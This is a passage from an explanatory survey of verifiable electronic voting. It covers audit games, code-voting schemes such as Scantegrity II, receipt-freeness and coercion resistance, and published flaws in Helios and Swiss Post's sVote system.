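Culnane and Teague, whose analysis Jamroga sets out and partly disputes, asked what advice officials could give voters. They treated the audit as a game. The voter picks the round in which to cast a ballot, and the cheater who rigged the device picks the round in which it will first alter one. The cheater succeeds if the two rounds are the same. Culnane and Teague wanted advice that formed a Nash equilibrium, so that a voter would have no reason to depart from it once the cheater had adapted to it.

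They found that simple rules fail this test. If the voter always does a fixed number of audits, a cheating device can predict which ballot the voter will cast. The common advice to toss a coin each time to decide whether to audit or cast also fails. The voter may cast at any moment, which ends the device's chance to cheat, so a device that is going to cheat does best to alter the first ballot. But a voter who expects this should always audit the first ballot instead of tossing a coin.

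Culnane and Teague had more success with a version in which the voter makes several encrypted ballots at once, casts one at random and opens the rest to check them. If she makes five identical ballots, a device that alters one has a one-in-five chance of picking the one she casts, but the four opened ballots reveal her choice. If she makes the ballots different to hide her choice, a device that can predict her politics can again guess which one she will cast.

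They also argued that limiting the number of audits makes the check useless. A device can safely cheat on the last permitted ballot, so the voter should cast the one before it. But the device would then cheat on that one, and so on back to the first. Jamroga shows that this reasoning fails at its second step. If the voter were certain to cast the earlier ballot, the device would alter it, and she would then do better to audit it, so her best course is to stay unpredictable.

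In Jamroga's example, the voter may open at most one ballot. A vote cast correctly is worth 2 points to her, a stolen vote costs her 3, and an audit costs her 1. The cheat gains 1 point from a stolen vote and loses 4 if caught. In equilibrium, the voter casts her first ballot five times in six. This is simple enough to follow, but her average payoff is −1.75, so she would do better to stay at home. (Jamroga prints the figure as −7/6, but the terms of the sum come to −7/4.)

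Jamroga's solution relies on the cheat being able to study voters' habits, while voters can't study the cheat. A voter should therefore settle on a habit and let the cheat respond to it. If she casts the first ballot only 80% of the time, the cheat no longer gains by altering that ballot, and her average payoff rises to 0.8. But the cheat then waits for the second ballot, which the rules don't allow her to audit, so in this model every voter who has used her one audit loses her vote. Jamroga recommends a limit like this on audits, but it seems safe only if the device can't tell a second ballot from a first, for instance because voters change machines after an audit.

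The conclusions of these models all depend on how much a cheat loses by being caught. In a polling station, one proven failure could lead officials to examine every machine and throw out hundreds of votes. A failure on a home computer that one or two people use may have no consequences, especially if the voter cannot prove that the computer was at fault.

### Codes in invisible ink

Another approach is to prepare the ballots before anyone knows who will receive them. *Scantegrity II*, by Chaum, Carback and colleagues, adds this kind of check to the optical-scan ballots that many American voters already use. Takoma Park used the system in 2009, in what Carback, Clark and Conway (2010) describe as the first binding government election to use end-to-end verification with ballot privacy.

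The ballot lists the candidates in the usual order, with an oval beside each name. Each oval contains a random confirmation code in invisible ink. When Alice fills in an oval with a special pen, the oval turns dark enough for the scanner to read and the code appears. She can copy the code onto a slip at the bottom of the ballot, tear off the slip and take it home. She can also ignore the code and vote as she always has.

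Before the election, the officials generate four linked tables. In Chaum and colleagues' worked example, the code beside Carl on ballot 0002 is J3K.

| Table | Entry for Carl on ballot 0002 | What the public sees before the election |
|---|---|---|
| P | J3K, under Carl's name | Nothing |
| Q | J3K, in first place because each row is in shuffled order | A commitment to the code |
| R | A row with one pointer to that place in Q and another to a cell in S | Commitments to both pointers |
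| S | An empty cell in Carl's column | The empty table |

If Alice votes for Carl, the officials afterwards open the commitment to J3K, and the code appears on the website beside ballot 0002. They also flag the matching row of R and the matching cell of S. Anyone can then count the flags in each column of S to find the result.

To show that the flags are in the right places, the officials use randomized partial checking, which Jakobsson and colleagues devised for mix-nets. A random draw decides which of the two pointers they open in each row of R. If they open the pointer to Q, anyone can check that a flagged row leads to a posted code and an unflagged row to an unposted one. If they open the pointer to S, anyone can check that the row in R and the entry it leads to in S are either both flagged or both unflagged. An official who moves Alice's flag from Carl's column to Bob's has at least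 a 50% chance of being caught.

The posted code does not reveal Alice's vote, because the officials chose the codes at random for each ballot. Its position in Q doesn't reveal her vote either, because they shuffled each row separately. The row of R that would connect J3K to Carl is open at only one end. If enough officials combined their shares of a secret number, they could regenerate table P and make the connection.

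Partial checking still reveals a little about individual votes. *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009), a longer paper published a year later, therefore has officials commit to several independent sets of tables and audit them in a new way that reveals nothing more about the votes. The chance of cheating undetected no longer depends on how many votes somebody changes, and it falls exponentially with the number of sets.

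A misprinted ballot could pass all of these checks. If somebody swapped the codes for Bob and Carl at the printer's and rigged the software to match, a voter who marked Bob would see J3K, find J3K on the website and never learn that the vote had counted for Carl. So any voter may ask for two ballots and pick one to audit. A poll worker stamps that ballot so that nobody can cast it, and the pen reveals all its codes. After the election, the voter can check on the website that each code belongs to the candidate it was printed beside.

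This is a challenge audit on paper, and the formula (1 − q)^k applies again, with k now the number of misprinted ballots. But the voter chooses which ballot to audit before marking either, so the audit reveals nothing about her vote. Selective cheating is also much harder, because the printer cannot know who will get which ballot. Popoveniuc and Vora point out in *A framework for secure electronic voting* that officials can also audit leftover ballots, which raises q without any effort by voters.

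Prêt à Voter, which shuffles the list of candidates, relies on the same kind of printing audit. The voter keeps the half of the ballot with the cross, so she gets a receipt without copying anything, and her vote stays hidden from the scanner. According to Popoveniuc and Vora, the drawbacks are that officials cannot list the candidates in a fixed order or recount the ballots by hand. Scantegrity II allows both, but the voter has to write down the code herself.

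### Who is at fault when a code is wrong?

Suppose Alice's slip shows the code J3K, but the website shows TC3. The officials may have changed her vote, she may have copied the code wrongly, or she may be lying to discredit the election. In *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, Ali and Murray (2016) use the term "accountability" for a voter's ability to prove such a failure to the authorities without revealing how she voted.

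One solution is for the voting system or an official to sign the receipt. If a signed receipt disagrees with the bulletin board, the board must be wrong, provided that nobody can forge the signature. Alice's slip proves nothing on its own because she wrote it herself.

In Scantegrity II, Alice's evidence is that she knows the code. Officials can open the commitments to all the codes on ballot 0002 in shuffled order, without revealing which candidate each belongs to. If J3K is not among them, they can dismiss the complaint, unless the printing audits have also turned up bad ballots. If it is among them, Alice could hardly have learned it without filling in that oval. With three-character codes drawn from 30 symbols, and two unposted codes on the ballot, a liar's guess would succeed about once in 13,500 attempts. If many people file false complaints, a few may still guess correctly, so officials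 set a statistical threshold for treating complaints as evidence of fraud.

A dishonest voter could try to get a real code from a ballot she never casts by marking a candidate, claiming a mistake and asking for a new ballot. In the 2009 design, the slip therefore has two serial numbers in another invisible ink, which a poll worker reveals only after the voter has cast the ballot. Without those numbers, she cannot make a claim on the website. Blank votes are a harder problem, because if Alice chooses nobody for mayor and an official adds a vote, she has no code to dispute it with. Chaum and colleagues prefer to make voters like her select "none of the above", which has its own code, though they concede that this makes the system less convenient.

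Helios gives a voter much weaker evidence than Scantegrity II, which puts the codes on paper before a dispute begins so that officials can compare them with her story. If Alice opens a Helios ballot and finds a vote for Bob, she knows that something is wrong, but nobody else saw which name she clicked, so she can't prove that she didn't choose Bob herself, by mistake or on purpose. If the code on the bulletin board differs from the one she wrote down, she has only her note and perhaps an e-mail from the server, and either would be easy to fake. Her audit can convince her that the election is unsafe without convincing anyone else. However, Helios needs no printers, special ink or polling stations, and its voters can vote from home.

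### Newer proposals

*Peel and Vote*, by Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues, removes the need to copy codes. Each candidate's name has a removable flap with an encrypted vote on the back. The voter peels off one flap to choose that candidate and keeps it as a receipt. Peeling off every flap audits the ballot, and officials do this to all unused ballots after the polls close. They publish the ballots in batches whose random numbers cancel out, so anyone can work out a batch's total without a decryption key. But if even one ballot is missing, the public can't work out that batch's total. If 0.5% of ballots go missing, the public can check about 61% of batches of 100 and 37% of batches of 200.

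*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) makes audits part of the voting procedure, so they no longer depend on voters deciding to check. The voter's device splits the vote into shares, commits to each share, and sends each commitment to a different server. Each server adds its own randomness and posts the result. A random choice then decides whether the voter casts this submission or audits it. In an audit, the servers reveal their randomness, the device checks that the posted results match the commitments it sent, and the voter starts again. All messages are signed, so a server that changes a commitment leaves proof that it did so. This handles disputes better than Helios does.

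The audit requires an average of two submissions per vote and gives limited protection. The paper puts the chance of successful cheating at 1/2^k after k audits. But a coin toss decides whether each submission is audited, so this is the chance of altering k submissions without being caught. A server that alters only one escapes half the time. More seriously, the audit tests only the servers, not the voter's own device. If Alice's phone commits to a vote for Bob against her wishes, the servers will post that vote unchanged and every audit will pass. Rojjha and colleagues say their protocol works with untrusted devices, but the steps they describe do not include a check of what the phone first put into the commitments.

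Gat, who objected that voters cannot understand cryptographic proofs, proposes a system that doesn't use them. A transparent lottery machine in the booth draws a number, and the voter chooses a candidate on a screen. The voting machine marks a paper ballot and prints a receipt with one number beside each candidate. The voter's own number appears beside her choice, and the others belong to earlier voters who chose those candidates. She checks that the number beside her choice matches the lottery balls, puts the ballot in a box, and later looks for her number in a public list of numbers and votes. The list is divided into sections of around 5,000 votes, short enough for a person to check on paper.

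The lottery machine also makes it hard to give two like-minded voters the same pseudonym, which was the weakness of the simpler scheme Benaloh and colleagues described. Even if somebody rigs the draw, every wrong guess about a vote puts the same number beside two different candidates. Gat estimates that in an election with ten million voters, a cheat who guessed right 90% of the time could steal only about 180 votes before the repeated numbers looked suspicious. Disputes are also simpler to settle. Every pair on a genuine receipt should be in the public list, so a voter can report a missing pair without saying whether it was hers, and officials can recount the paper ballots.

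Gat's scheme gives up privacy. The voting machine records each voter's number and choice, and anyone who obtains those records and sees a voter's receipt can work out how that person voted. A buyer could also offer money for the number of a vote for a particular candidate, and a voter who sent her number from the booth would probably be the first to claim it. Gat accepts this weakness to get a check that anyone can follow, and argues that postal voting and smartphone cameras already let people prove how they voted.

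## Why must a voter be unable to prove how they voted?

If Alice can't prove how she voted, she can take a vote buyer's money, vote as she pleases and swear that she kept the bargain. A buyer who knows this has little reason to pay her. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) mention a website that auctioned votes at the time, where buyers had only the sellers' word. They worried that internet elections would give buyers much better evidence. The same evidence would help an employer who threatens to sack anyone who votes the wrong way.

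### A receipt from Helios

Helios can provide such evidence. In the earlier example with the public key 8, Alice's encrypted yes is (10, 7), and it appears on the bulletin board next to her name. She tells the buyer that she used the random number 3. He computes 5^3 = 10 and 5^1 × 8^3 = 7 (modulo 23), finds the same pair on the board and knows that she voted yes. She can't lie to him about her vote, because no random number encrypts a no as (10, 7).

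The Helios page deletes the random number when Alice casts her ballot, but the page runs on her own computer, where another program could keep a copy. The buyer may not need the number. Juels and colleagues point out that in systems of this kind he can encrypt a ballot himself, give it to Alice to cast and look for it on the board. Alice's confirmation code is harmless on its own, since it identifies her ballot without revealing her choice.

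A receipt is evidence that would convince a third party how someone voted, and it need not involve cryptography. Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013), in *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems*, recount a trick that vote buyers apparently used in Italy, where some ballots let voters list their choices in any order. A buyer could assign each voter a different order and check after the count that a ballot with that order had appeared. Someone who wants to suppress votes can use a write-in line in a similar way. He tells each voter to write in a different string of random letters, and when the strings appear in the results, he knows that the voters wasted their votes.

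Benaloh and Tuinstra, who described the Italian trick in 1994, concluded that a voting system has to enforce secrecy, because voters who are free to give it up can also be forced to. Their requirement, receipt-freeness, is that voters cannot obtain a receipt proving how they voted, even if they want one.

Receipts would also be a problem for a mediator. In Chicken, the mediator's advice works only if neither driver knows what the other was told, and a receipt would let one driver bully the other into proving it. If no proof is possible, a driver who was told C can claim to have been told D, and the bully can't safely ignore the claim.

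### Threats that need no receipt

Juels and colleagues found receipt-freeness too weak, because a coercer can do a lot of damage without learning how anyone voted. For example, he can order Alice to stay at home. If the bulletin board lists everyone who voted, as it does in the original Helios, he can check whether she obeyed by looking for her name.

A coercer can also make a voter choose at random. If the system lists the candidates in a different secret order on every ballot, he can tell her to mark the top box and check that she did. Even when neither of them knows which candidate gets the vote, he benefits if he targets voters who mostly support the candidate he opposes. Suppose that candidate has the support of 800 of the 1,000 voters in a district, and the only rival has the other 200. If all 1,000 vote at random, the lead of 600 shrinks to about zero.

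Finally, he can demand Alice's password or secret key and vote in her place. The receipt-free systems of the time let him check that the key was genuine, so she couldn't give him a false one.

A system is coercion-resistant if voters can escape someone who gives them orders during the vote, without that person being able to tell. Juels and colleagues define this with a game. Alice tosses a coin. On heads, she gives the coercer a fake key and secretly casts her own vote. On tails, she gives him the real key and doesn't vote. The coercer may cast ballots with whatever key he received, studies the board and the result, and guesses how the coin fell. The measure of his power is

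|P(he guesses correctly in the real election) − P(he guesses correctly from the result alone)|,

and a coercion-resistant system keeps this difference negligibly small.

The definition subtracts the second probability because the result can reveal what Alice did under any voting system. If the coercer knows that the other hundred voters will all vote, a total of 101 shows that she voted too. If he knows that everyone else is voting Republican, a single Democratic vote must be hers. Alice's safety therefore depends on how uncertain the coercer is about what the other voters will do. Officials can increase his uncertainty by adding blank and invalid ballots, but in a group as small as the two drivers in Chicken, each person's choice is hard to hide.

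### What each defence assumes

The traditional defence is the polling booth, which Benaloh and Tuinstra's scheme relies on. As Jonker and colleagues describe it, the authority posts an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1 in random order and tells Alice in the booth which is which. She then votes by publicly announcing "the first" or "the second".

Alice has to know that the authority told her the truth, so the authority also posts a series of extra pairs and tells her the order of each. For each extra pair, a bit from a public random source then determines whether the authority decrypts the pair or shows whether its order matches that of Alice's pair. To lie about her pair without being caught, the authority would have to guess every bit in advance.

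Alice can lie to a coercer afterwards by reversing what she heard about her own pair and about every pair that the authority compared with it. Her story still fits everything on the board. The lie fails if the coercer heard the authority's claims before the random bits were revealed. The scheme also handles only two options, and Hirt and Sako later showed how to make a receipt in an extended version.

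Another defence changes the encrypted ballot after Alice has made it. *Yes, we have no receipts* (2016), a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, describes a system called BeleniosRF that does this. The server re-encrypts each ballot, as a mix-net does. In the earlier example, re-encryption added 4 to the random number 3, which turned (10, 7) into (17, 14). Alice knows the 3 but not the new number, 7, so she can't use it to prove what the new ballot contains. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge techniques stop the server from changing her vote.

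She could still show the buyer (10, 7) and the number 3, but he can't tell whether that was the ballot she sent unless he watches her connection or the server helps him. Earlier designs gave the server's job to a trusted outsider or a smart card. Hirt found that in one of these designs the outsider could help a voter cast an invalid vote that falsified the result, and smart cards for every voter may cost too much in a large election.

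If somebody else changes Alice's ballot, she needs proof that her vote is still in it, but she must not be able to use that proof as a receipt. Juels and colleagues broke one smart-card system that used an interactive proof by having the coercer choose Alice's challenge in advance. If Alice had picked the challenge herself, she could have made up the whole exchange, but she couldn't have faked an answer to the coercer's challenge, so the record would convince him.

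A designated-verifier proof avoids this problem because it convinces only its intended recipient, who could have forged it. The server proves the statement "this ballot contains a yes, or I know Alice's private key", with the same either/or technique that voters use to prove that a ballot contains 0 or 1. Alice knows that the server doesn't have her key, so she concludes that the ballot contains a yes. The coercer learns nothing, because Alice does have the key and could have produced the same proof for a ballot containing a no.

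Alice can forge the server's proof only if she has her key. If the coercer created the key for her and kept it to himself, he knows that she couldn't have forged anything. Hirt and Sako therefore added a step in which voters prove that they know their own keys. The coercer also must not see the server's proof arrive, since he would then know that Alice didn't forge it.

### Fake credentials

The defences so far do nothing for a voter whose coercer demands her key or orders her to stay at home. Juels and colleagues designed a protocol in which Alice can hand over a worthless key that looks exactly like a real one. It works as follows:

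1. The registrar checks that Alice is entitled to vote and gives her a random string, which is her credential. The public voter roll shows her name beside an encryption of the credential.
2. To vote, Alice encrypts her choice and, separately, her credential. She adds zero-knowledge proofs that she knows both and that her choice is a listed candidate, and posts the ballot through an anonymous channel, without her name.
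3. After voting closes, the trustees discard ballots with faulty proofs. They then look for ballots with the same credential and keep only one of them, such as the latest. For this they use a plaintext equivalence test, which shows whether two encrypted values are equal and reveals nothing else.
4. A mix-net shuffles and re-encrypts the ballots, keeping each choice with its credential. The trustees also put the encrypted credentials from the voter roll through a mix-net.
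5. The trustees compare the credential on each ballot with those from the roll, and discard any ballot without a match.
6. They decrypt the choices on the remaining ballots and count them.

When a coercer demands her credential, Alice gives him a random string instead. If he asks again, she repeats the same string. He can cast a ballot with it, and the ballot will appear on the board like any other. The trustees discard it in step 5, but by then the mix-net has shuffled the ballots, so he can't tell whether his was discarded. Alice still votes with her real credential. If he has ordered her to stay at home or to vote at random, he can't find out whether she obeyed, because no ballot carries a name.

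The proof that the choice is a listed candidate also stops a coercer from using an invalid choice as a marker, the way he could use a write-in. The registrar may want to prove to Alice that her credential matches the encrypted one on the roll. If she can't erase that proof, it has to be a designated-verifier proof, so that she can forge one for the fake credential.

The scheme depends on several assumptions. Alice must receive her credential over an untappable channel, meaning one where an outsider can learn nothing about what is sent. Ordinary encryption isn't enough, because a coercer could record the encrypted message and make her decrypt it later. Juels and colleagues suggest registration by post or in person. The registrar must not leak credentials, and most of the trustees must be honest. Voters also need anonymous access to the board, for example from a library computer, and a moment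 when nobody is watching them. User trials would need to test whether ordinary people can keep a credential safe and lie about it convincingly.

The protocol is also slow. With 10,000 ballots and 10,000 names on the roll, the trustees may need 100 million comparisons in step 5 alone, and ten times as many voters would mean a hundred times as many comparisons. Juels and colleagues therefore considered the protocol practical only for small elections. They also left for future work a way for voters to check that the trustees had counted their votes.

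A system called Civitas later implemented the design and divided the registrar's job among several parties. But Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, found a weakness in the protocol and in every system with the same general structure. The steps where the trustees remove ballots before the count can reveal information when people vote more than once. The paper's repair requires even more computation.

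### Voting again

A simpler idea is to let Alice obey the coercer and then replace her vote. She votes while he watches, then votes again after he leaves, and only her last ballot counts. She doesn't need to hide a credential or produce a fake one. But she needs time alone between the coercer's last visit and the close of voting, and he must not be able to see that she has voted again.

The DeVoS voting system hides repeat votes by dividing the voting period into rounds. In each round, a trusted party posts a re-encrypted copy of the previous ballot for everyone who hasn't voted that round, so a new entry beside Alice's name could be either a new vote or a copy. However, a coercer who stays with her until voting closes can still control her final vote.

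In 2024, Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a protocol to deal with such last-minute coercion without giving voters a secret in advance. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) explain how it works and how to break it in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, to which a trusted server adds extra ballots as camouflage. Alice remembers which positions in the record hold the ballots she cast freely, and each new ballot includes an encrypted list of those positions. The server treats a correct list as a sign that she is voting freely.

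When Alice is coerced, she gives the coercer a false list. The server accepts the coercer's ballot, then adds another that copies the last vote Alice cast freely. Only the copy counts, so it doesn't matter whether she voted privately before or after the coercion.

The flaw is that a coercer can guess the list. A record of ten ballots allows 1,024 lists, but only ten if Alice has voted exactly once, as most people do. Qiao and colleagues modelled voters on Estonia's 2021 local elections, which had the most repeat voting of the five elections they considered. Even there, about 95% of online voters voted only once. If the server imitates this behaviour, as Loki's designers proposed, about 84% of records contain at most two ballots. A coercer with time to cast three ballots then has at least an 80% chance of deciding Alice's vote, and one with time to cast a single ballot has about a 27% chance.

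Alice can't easily undo the damage, because the server now treats the coercer's ballot as one of hers. To vote again, she would have to guess which of his ballots it had accepted. The extra ballots also help the coercer check whether she obeys an order to abstain. The server adds at least one ballot to every record, so a record with only one shows that she didn't vote. If she votes, her record will contain at least two, and she can't show him that she abstained.

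Qiao and colleagues then prove that the problem extends beyond Loki. Their theorem covers systems in which the voter attaches a signal to each ballot, the server accepts or rejects the signal, and the last accepted ballot counts. The signal may be empty, so the theorem also covers ordinary revoting. No such system can resist coercion if Alice's only private moment may come at any time and she and the authorities share no secret beforehand. The theorem also assumes that the server accepts an honest first signal, that honestly made ballots pass the public checks, that the server judges Alice's signal only from data about Alice, and that there is a real chance she votes in each of the first two time slots.

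Without such a secret, a coercer who has Alice's signing key starts with everything she has. If a later ballot easily replaces an earlier one, he votes after her; if it doesn't, he votes first, and she can't replace his ballot. Qiao and colleagues believe that all known coercion-resistant protocols meet the theorem's conditions, though the theorem wouldn't cover a system that didn't count the last accepted ballot. Voters with a guaranteed private moment at the end of the voting period also wouldn't need the shared secret.

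Their own repair, CR-Loki, replaces the guessable list with a random credential, as in the protocol of Juels and colleagues. The server also adds ballots to every record in every time slot, so that abstaining looks the same as voting. The work grows only in proportion to the number of ballots. But voters have to trust the server more, because it creates the credentials and sees them unencrypted, so a corrupt server could betray Alice to a coercer.

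### What no system can do

The trade-offs in these designs follow from more general limits. *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, by Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, proves two impossibility results for elections that add up the votes for each candidate, let officials work out who voted, and use no private channels or other physical protection.

According to their first theorem, such an election can't have both universal verifiability and unconditional privacy unless every registered voter votes. Unconditional privacy means that the bulletin board reveals nothing beyond the result, even to someone with unlimited computing power and time.

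Suppose somebody with that power copies the board and removes Alice's ballot. The remaining ballots also form a valid election, and universal verifiability means that only one total can pass the check for them. The attacker can find that total by trying every possible proof until one passes. If the total is 2 with Alice's ballot and 1 without it, she voted yes. The attack fails if the check rejects any board that lacks a registered voter's ballot, but then a single person could block the election by not voting.

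Systems like Helios offer only computational privacy, so they don't contradict the theorem. Their privacy holds against anyone who can't find the private key in a practical amount of time. But anyone can save a copy of the board today and try to find the key decades later, perhaps with the quantum computer that Keeler and Smyth warn about.

Moran and Naor made the opposite trade-off. In their system, the board holds commitments that someone with unlimited computing power could open to any vote, so no one can ever learn from the board how Alice voted. But a cheat with enough computing power during the election could open the commitments falsely and prove a wrong result. More than one total could then pass the check, so the system lacks universal verifiability in the strict sense the theorem uses.

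The second theorem rules out having both universal verifiability and receipt-freeness, and its proof generalizes the Helios example. Without private channels, Alice's ballot depends only on her identity, her vote, her random number and public information. If anyone can check the count, the ballot must correspond to exactly one vote. Alice can therefore prove how she voted by revealing her random number.

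Receipt-free systems avoid this by not meeting one of the assumptions. Benaloh and Tuinstra use a voting booth as a private channel. In BeleniosRF, the ballot on the board also depends on the server's random number, which Alice doesn't know. Juels and colleagues use a private channel for registration, and their protocol doesn't reveal who voted. So anyone who claims that an election is both verifiable and receipt-free should explain where the private channel is and who protects it.

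Chevallier-Mames and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of secrecy according to the election. In a national election, lasting privacy may matter more, because large-scale vote buying is hard to hide. In a shareholder vote, someone with 40% of the shares needs to buy only another 10% or so of the votes, and receipts would make that much easier.

Cortier and Lallemand (2018) show in *Voting* that privacy needs one kind of verifiability, even though these results make the two seem always opposed. In a system where voters send encrypted ballots to a server, trustees decrypt the total, and nobody can check anything, the server can learn how Alice voted without a decryption key. It keeps her ballot, replaces all the others with votes of its own choosing, and subtracts those votes from the announced result, which leaves Alice's vote. Some polling stations have as few as 20 voters,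 so the server might need to replace only 19 ballots.

Cortier and Lallemand prove more generally that an attacker who can drop or alter honest votes without detection can use this ability to break privacy. A system that protects privacy must therefore provide individual verifiability under the same trust assumptions, at least in the basic sense that the result includes every honest voter's vote. The proof applies to systems without anonymous channels, and it doesn't show that outsiders can check the count or that only eligible people voted. The proof is compatible with the first theorem of Chevallier-Mames and colleagues because it concerns computational rather than unconditional privacy.

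The finding matters in practice because some governments treat verifiability as optional. According to Cortier and Lallemand, France required only privacy at the time, while Switzerland required privacy first and set the level of verifiability by the share of voters who could vote electronically. The finding also exposes a gap in earlier proofs that Helios and Civitas keep votes secret. Those proofs assumed that the server would store every honest voter's ballot correctly, although the systems were supposed to protect privacy even if it didn't. A follow-up paper, *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy*, drops that assumption, distinguishes several levels of privacy against a dishonest bulletin board, and shows that each requires its own form of individual verifiability.

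## How have verifiable election systems failed?

Researchers have found serious flaws in several verifiable voting systems, including some that governments used. Some protocols contained mathematical errors, and some programs implemented sound mathematics incorrectly. In other cases every proof was true but established less than voters needed, or the people running the election made a mistake. Anyone can run the published checks on a finished election, but the checks would have passed despite most of these failures. Outsiders found the flaws by studying the design or the code.

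### Copied ballots

Chaum's mix-net discards duplicate ballots to protect secrecy, but Helios did not. In *Attacking and fixing Helios*, Cortier and Smyth (2011) showed that one voter could exploit this to learn another's vote without decrypting anything.

Suppose only Alice, Bob and Mallory vote. Mallory finds Alice's encrypted ballot on the bulletin board, copies it together with its proofs, and casts it as her own. She doesn't know what it contains, but it is a valid ballot, so every proof passes. When the result appears, Mallory learns that Alice chose the candidate with at least two votes, and that the remaining vote is Bob's.

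Anyone who compared the entries would notice an exact copy, but Mallory can disguise it. In Helios 3.0 she could add a certain public number to part of each proof, which changed the ballot's confirmation code but not the vote. She could also swap the encrypted numbers for two candidates. In a two-candidate race without blank votes, Alice's ballot and its swapped copy together give each candidate one vote, so subtracting those votes from the total reveals Bob's vote. Cortier and Smyth carried out these attacks on the real software in a mock election.

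In a larger electorate, Mallory needs accomplices. Cortier and Smyth used French legislative elections as an example, because each polling station publishes its own count. In Aulnay-sous-Bois they expected about 291 of a station's 832 registered voters to take part, and a medium-sized party to get about 38 votes. If nineteen people copied the ballot of a voter who supported that party, its count would rise by half. The attackers could recruit from the 541 people expected to stay at home, so nobody would have to give up a vote. Cortier and Smyth admit this statistical model is naive. But in the rural district of Toul, two polling stations had only 8 and 16 voters, so a handful of copies would be enough.

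Their repair rejects any ballot that contains an encrypted number already on the board, and accepts each proof in only one standard form. They also considered including the voter's identity in the hash, so that a copied proof would fail under another name. But then the device encrypting the vote would need the voter's identity, and could use it to estimate whether she was likely to audit the device. They proved that the simpler repair satisfies a formal definition of ballot secrecy.

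The error was in the protocol itself. It affected secrecy but left the count correct, so a perfect audit of the count would not have detected it.

### Proofs that leave out the claim

In a Fiat–Shamir proof, the hash must include the claim so that the prover commits to it before seeing the challenge. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi examined Helios, which used a weak version that left the claim out of the hash. Helios relied on these proofs for the trustees' keys, the validity of ballots and the decryption of the total.

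The earlier example shows how a cheat can exploit this. The private key is 6, and an honest key holder proves that it turns 5 into 8 and also turns c₁ = 9 into the hidden factor 3. Suppose now that the hash covers everything except c₁. The key holder publishes A = 17 and B = 2, claims a hidden factor of 3, receives the challenge 2 and answers 19. The first equation holds as before. The second requires a c₁ for which

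c₁^19 = 2 × 3² = 18 (modulo 23),

and 6 fits. Both equations now hold, so the proof appears to show that the private key turns 6 into 3, although it really turns 6 into 12. Whoever relies on the proof removes the wrong factor and gets the wrong total.

The trick works only if the cheat can influence c₁. In sVote, which the company Scytl developed for Swiss Post, each server both shuffled the ballots and partly decrypted them, so it could choose a suitable c₁ while re-encrypting. Haines, Lewis and colleagues found in *How not to prove your election outcome* that sVote had the same flaw as Helios. A dishonest server that obtained the random numbers from some voters' devices could turn votes it disliked into nonsense and still produce a false proof that it had decrypted them correctly. The official audit would formally pass, although the invalid ballots might raise suspicion.

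The repair is to include the whole claim in the hash. Smyth proved that this change gives the mix-net version of Helios both individual and universal verifiability. The official checker would not have revealed the problem, because it calculated the same incomplete hash. An independent checker that followed the same specification would have made the same mistake.

### The Swiss shuffle proof

Four Swiss cantons had used version 1.0 of sVote since 2016. Version 2.1 was a candidate for use by the whole electorate, but Swiss law required a public review of its code first. The system was meant to guarantee a correct result as long as at least one of its server-side components was honest. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed that a single dishonest server could change votes and still pass verification with a proof that it had only shuffled them. Thomas Haines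 in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern found the same flaw independently.

The flaw lay in the commitments. To commit to a number a, the server picks a random number r and publishes

H^r × G^a,

where H and G are public numbers. This binds the server only if it doesn't know which power of H equals G. Suppose that H is 5 and G is 8, again modulo 23. A server that commits to 1 with r = 3 publishes 11. If it knows that 8 is 5^6, it can also open 11 as a commitment to 2, by claiming that r was 19. The calculation 5^19 × 8^2 gives 11 as well. In general, if G = H^e, a commitment to a also opens as b when the server replaces r with r + e(a − b).

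Each sVote server generated its own public numbers by raising a fixed number to random exponents that it chose. The server therefore had secrets it was not supposed to have, and the commitments were binding only if it then erased those secrets from memory.

Bayer and Groth's shuffle proof, much like Wikström and Terelius's, compares weighted products of the incoming and outgoing ballots. Here the weights are powers of a random challenge x. The server first commits to the weights in shuffled order and proves that the committed values are a rearrangement of the original weights. It then proves that the two products encrypt the same value.

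Suppose that two ballots are for Carl, one is for Dana, and the contents of the fourth are hidden from the server. In this simplified example, the server leaves the ballots in order but replaces the second vote for Carl with one for Dana.

| Ballot | Vote going in | Vote coming out | Weight in the first part | Weight in the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carl | Carl | x | x + x² |
| 2 | Carl | Dana | x² | 0 |
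| 3 | Dana | Dana | x³ | x³ |
| 4 | Unknown | Unchanged | x⁴ | x⁴ |

In the first part of the proof, the server uses the honest weights. In the second part, it treats the same commitment as if it contained the weights in the last column. Carl's remaining vote carries the weight of both his original votes, and the false vote has a weight of zero, so its contents don't matter. Both sides encrypt the same value, and the proof passes. If the fourth vote is for somebody else, Dana wins an election that Carl should have won.

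To balance the equation, the server also needs the random numbers used to encrypt the ballots it manipulates. It could get these from a weak random number generator or from voters' infected computers, even though sVote was supposed to keep votes safe if those computers were compromised. Lewis and colleagues described another attack that doesn't need leaked numbers, but it only works if voters may choose several candidates and the software encodes one of them in a particular way.

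No later audit could have detected the fraud, because a false proof is indistinguishable from a genuine one. Lewis and colleagues published examples of false proofs that passed verification. Scytl had a formal proof of the system's security, but it assumed that the mix-net was sound.

The fix is to derive the public numbers from a hash function's output, so that nobody learns the secret exponents, and to have every checker confirm this. Haines and colleagues later learned that sVote already contained code for generating the numbers properly, but the program didn't use it. As far as they know, none of the official audits had noticed. They saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, though they point out that a saboteur would prefer a flaw that looked accidental. They also found similar faults in other mix-net software, including a student's extension to a Swiss voting library.

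The authorities used no version of sVote in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October. Public review had worked, although Lewis and colleagues got the code from an unofficial source and did not sign up for Swiss Post's test. Its terms barred participants from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange about it with the owners.

### True proofs that establish too little

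Another sVote flaw would have remained even if every proof had been sound. Each voter received by post a sheet with a secret code for every possible answer. After she voted, the system returned the codes for the answers it had recorded, and she compared them with her sheet. Her device had to prove that the codes it requested matched her encrypted vote.

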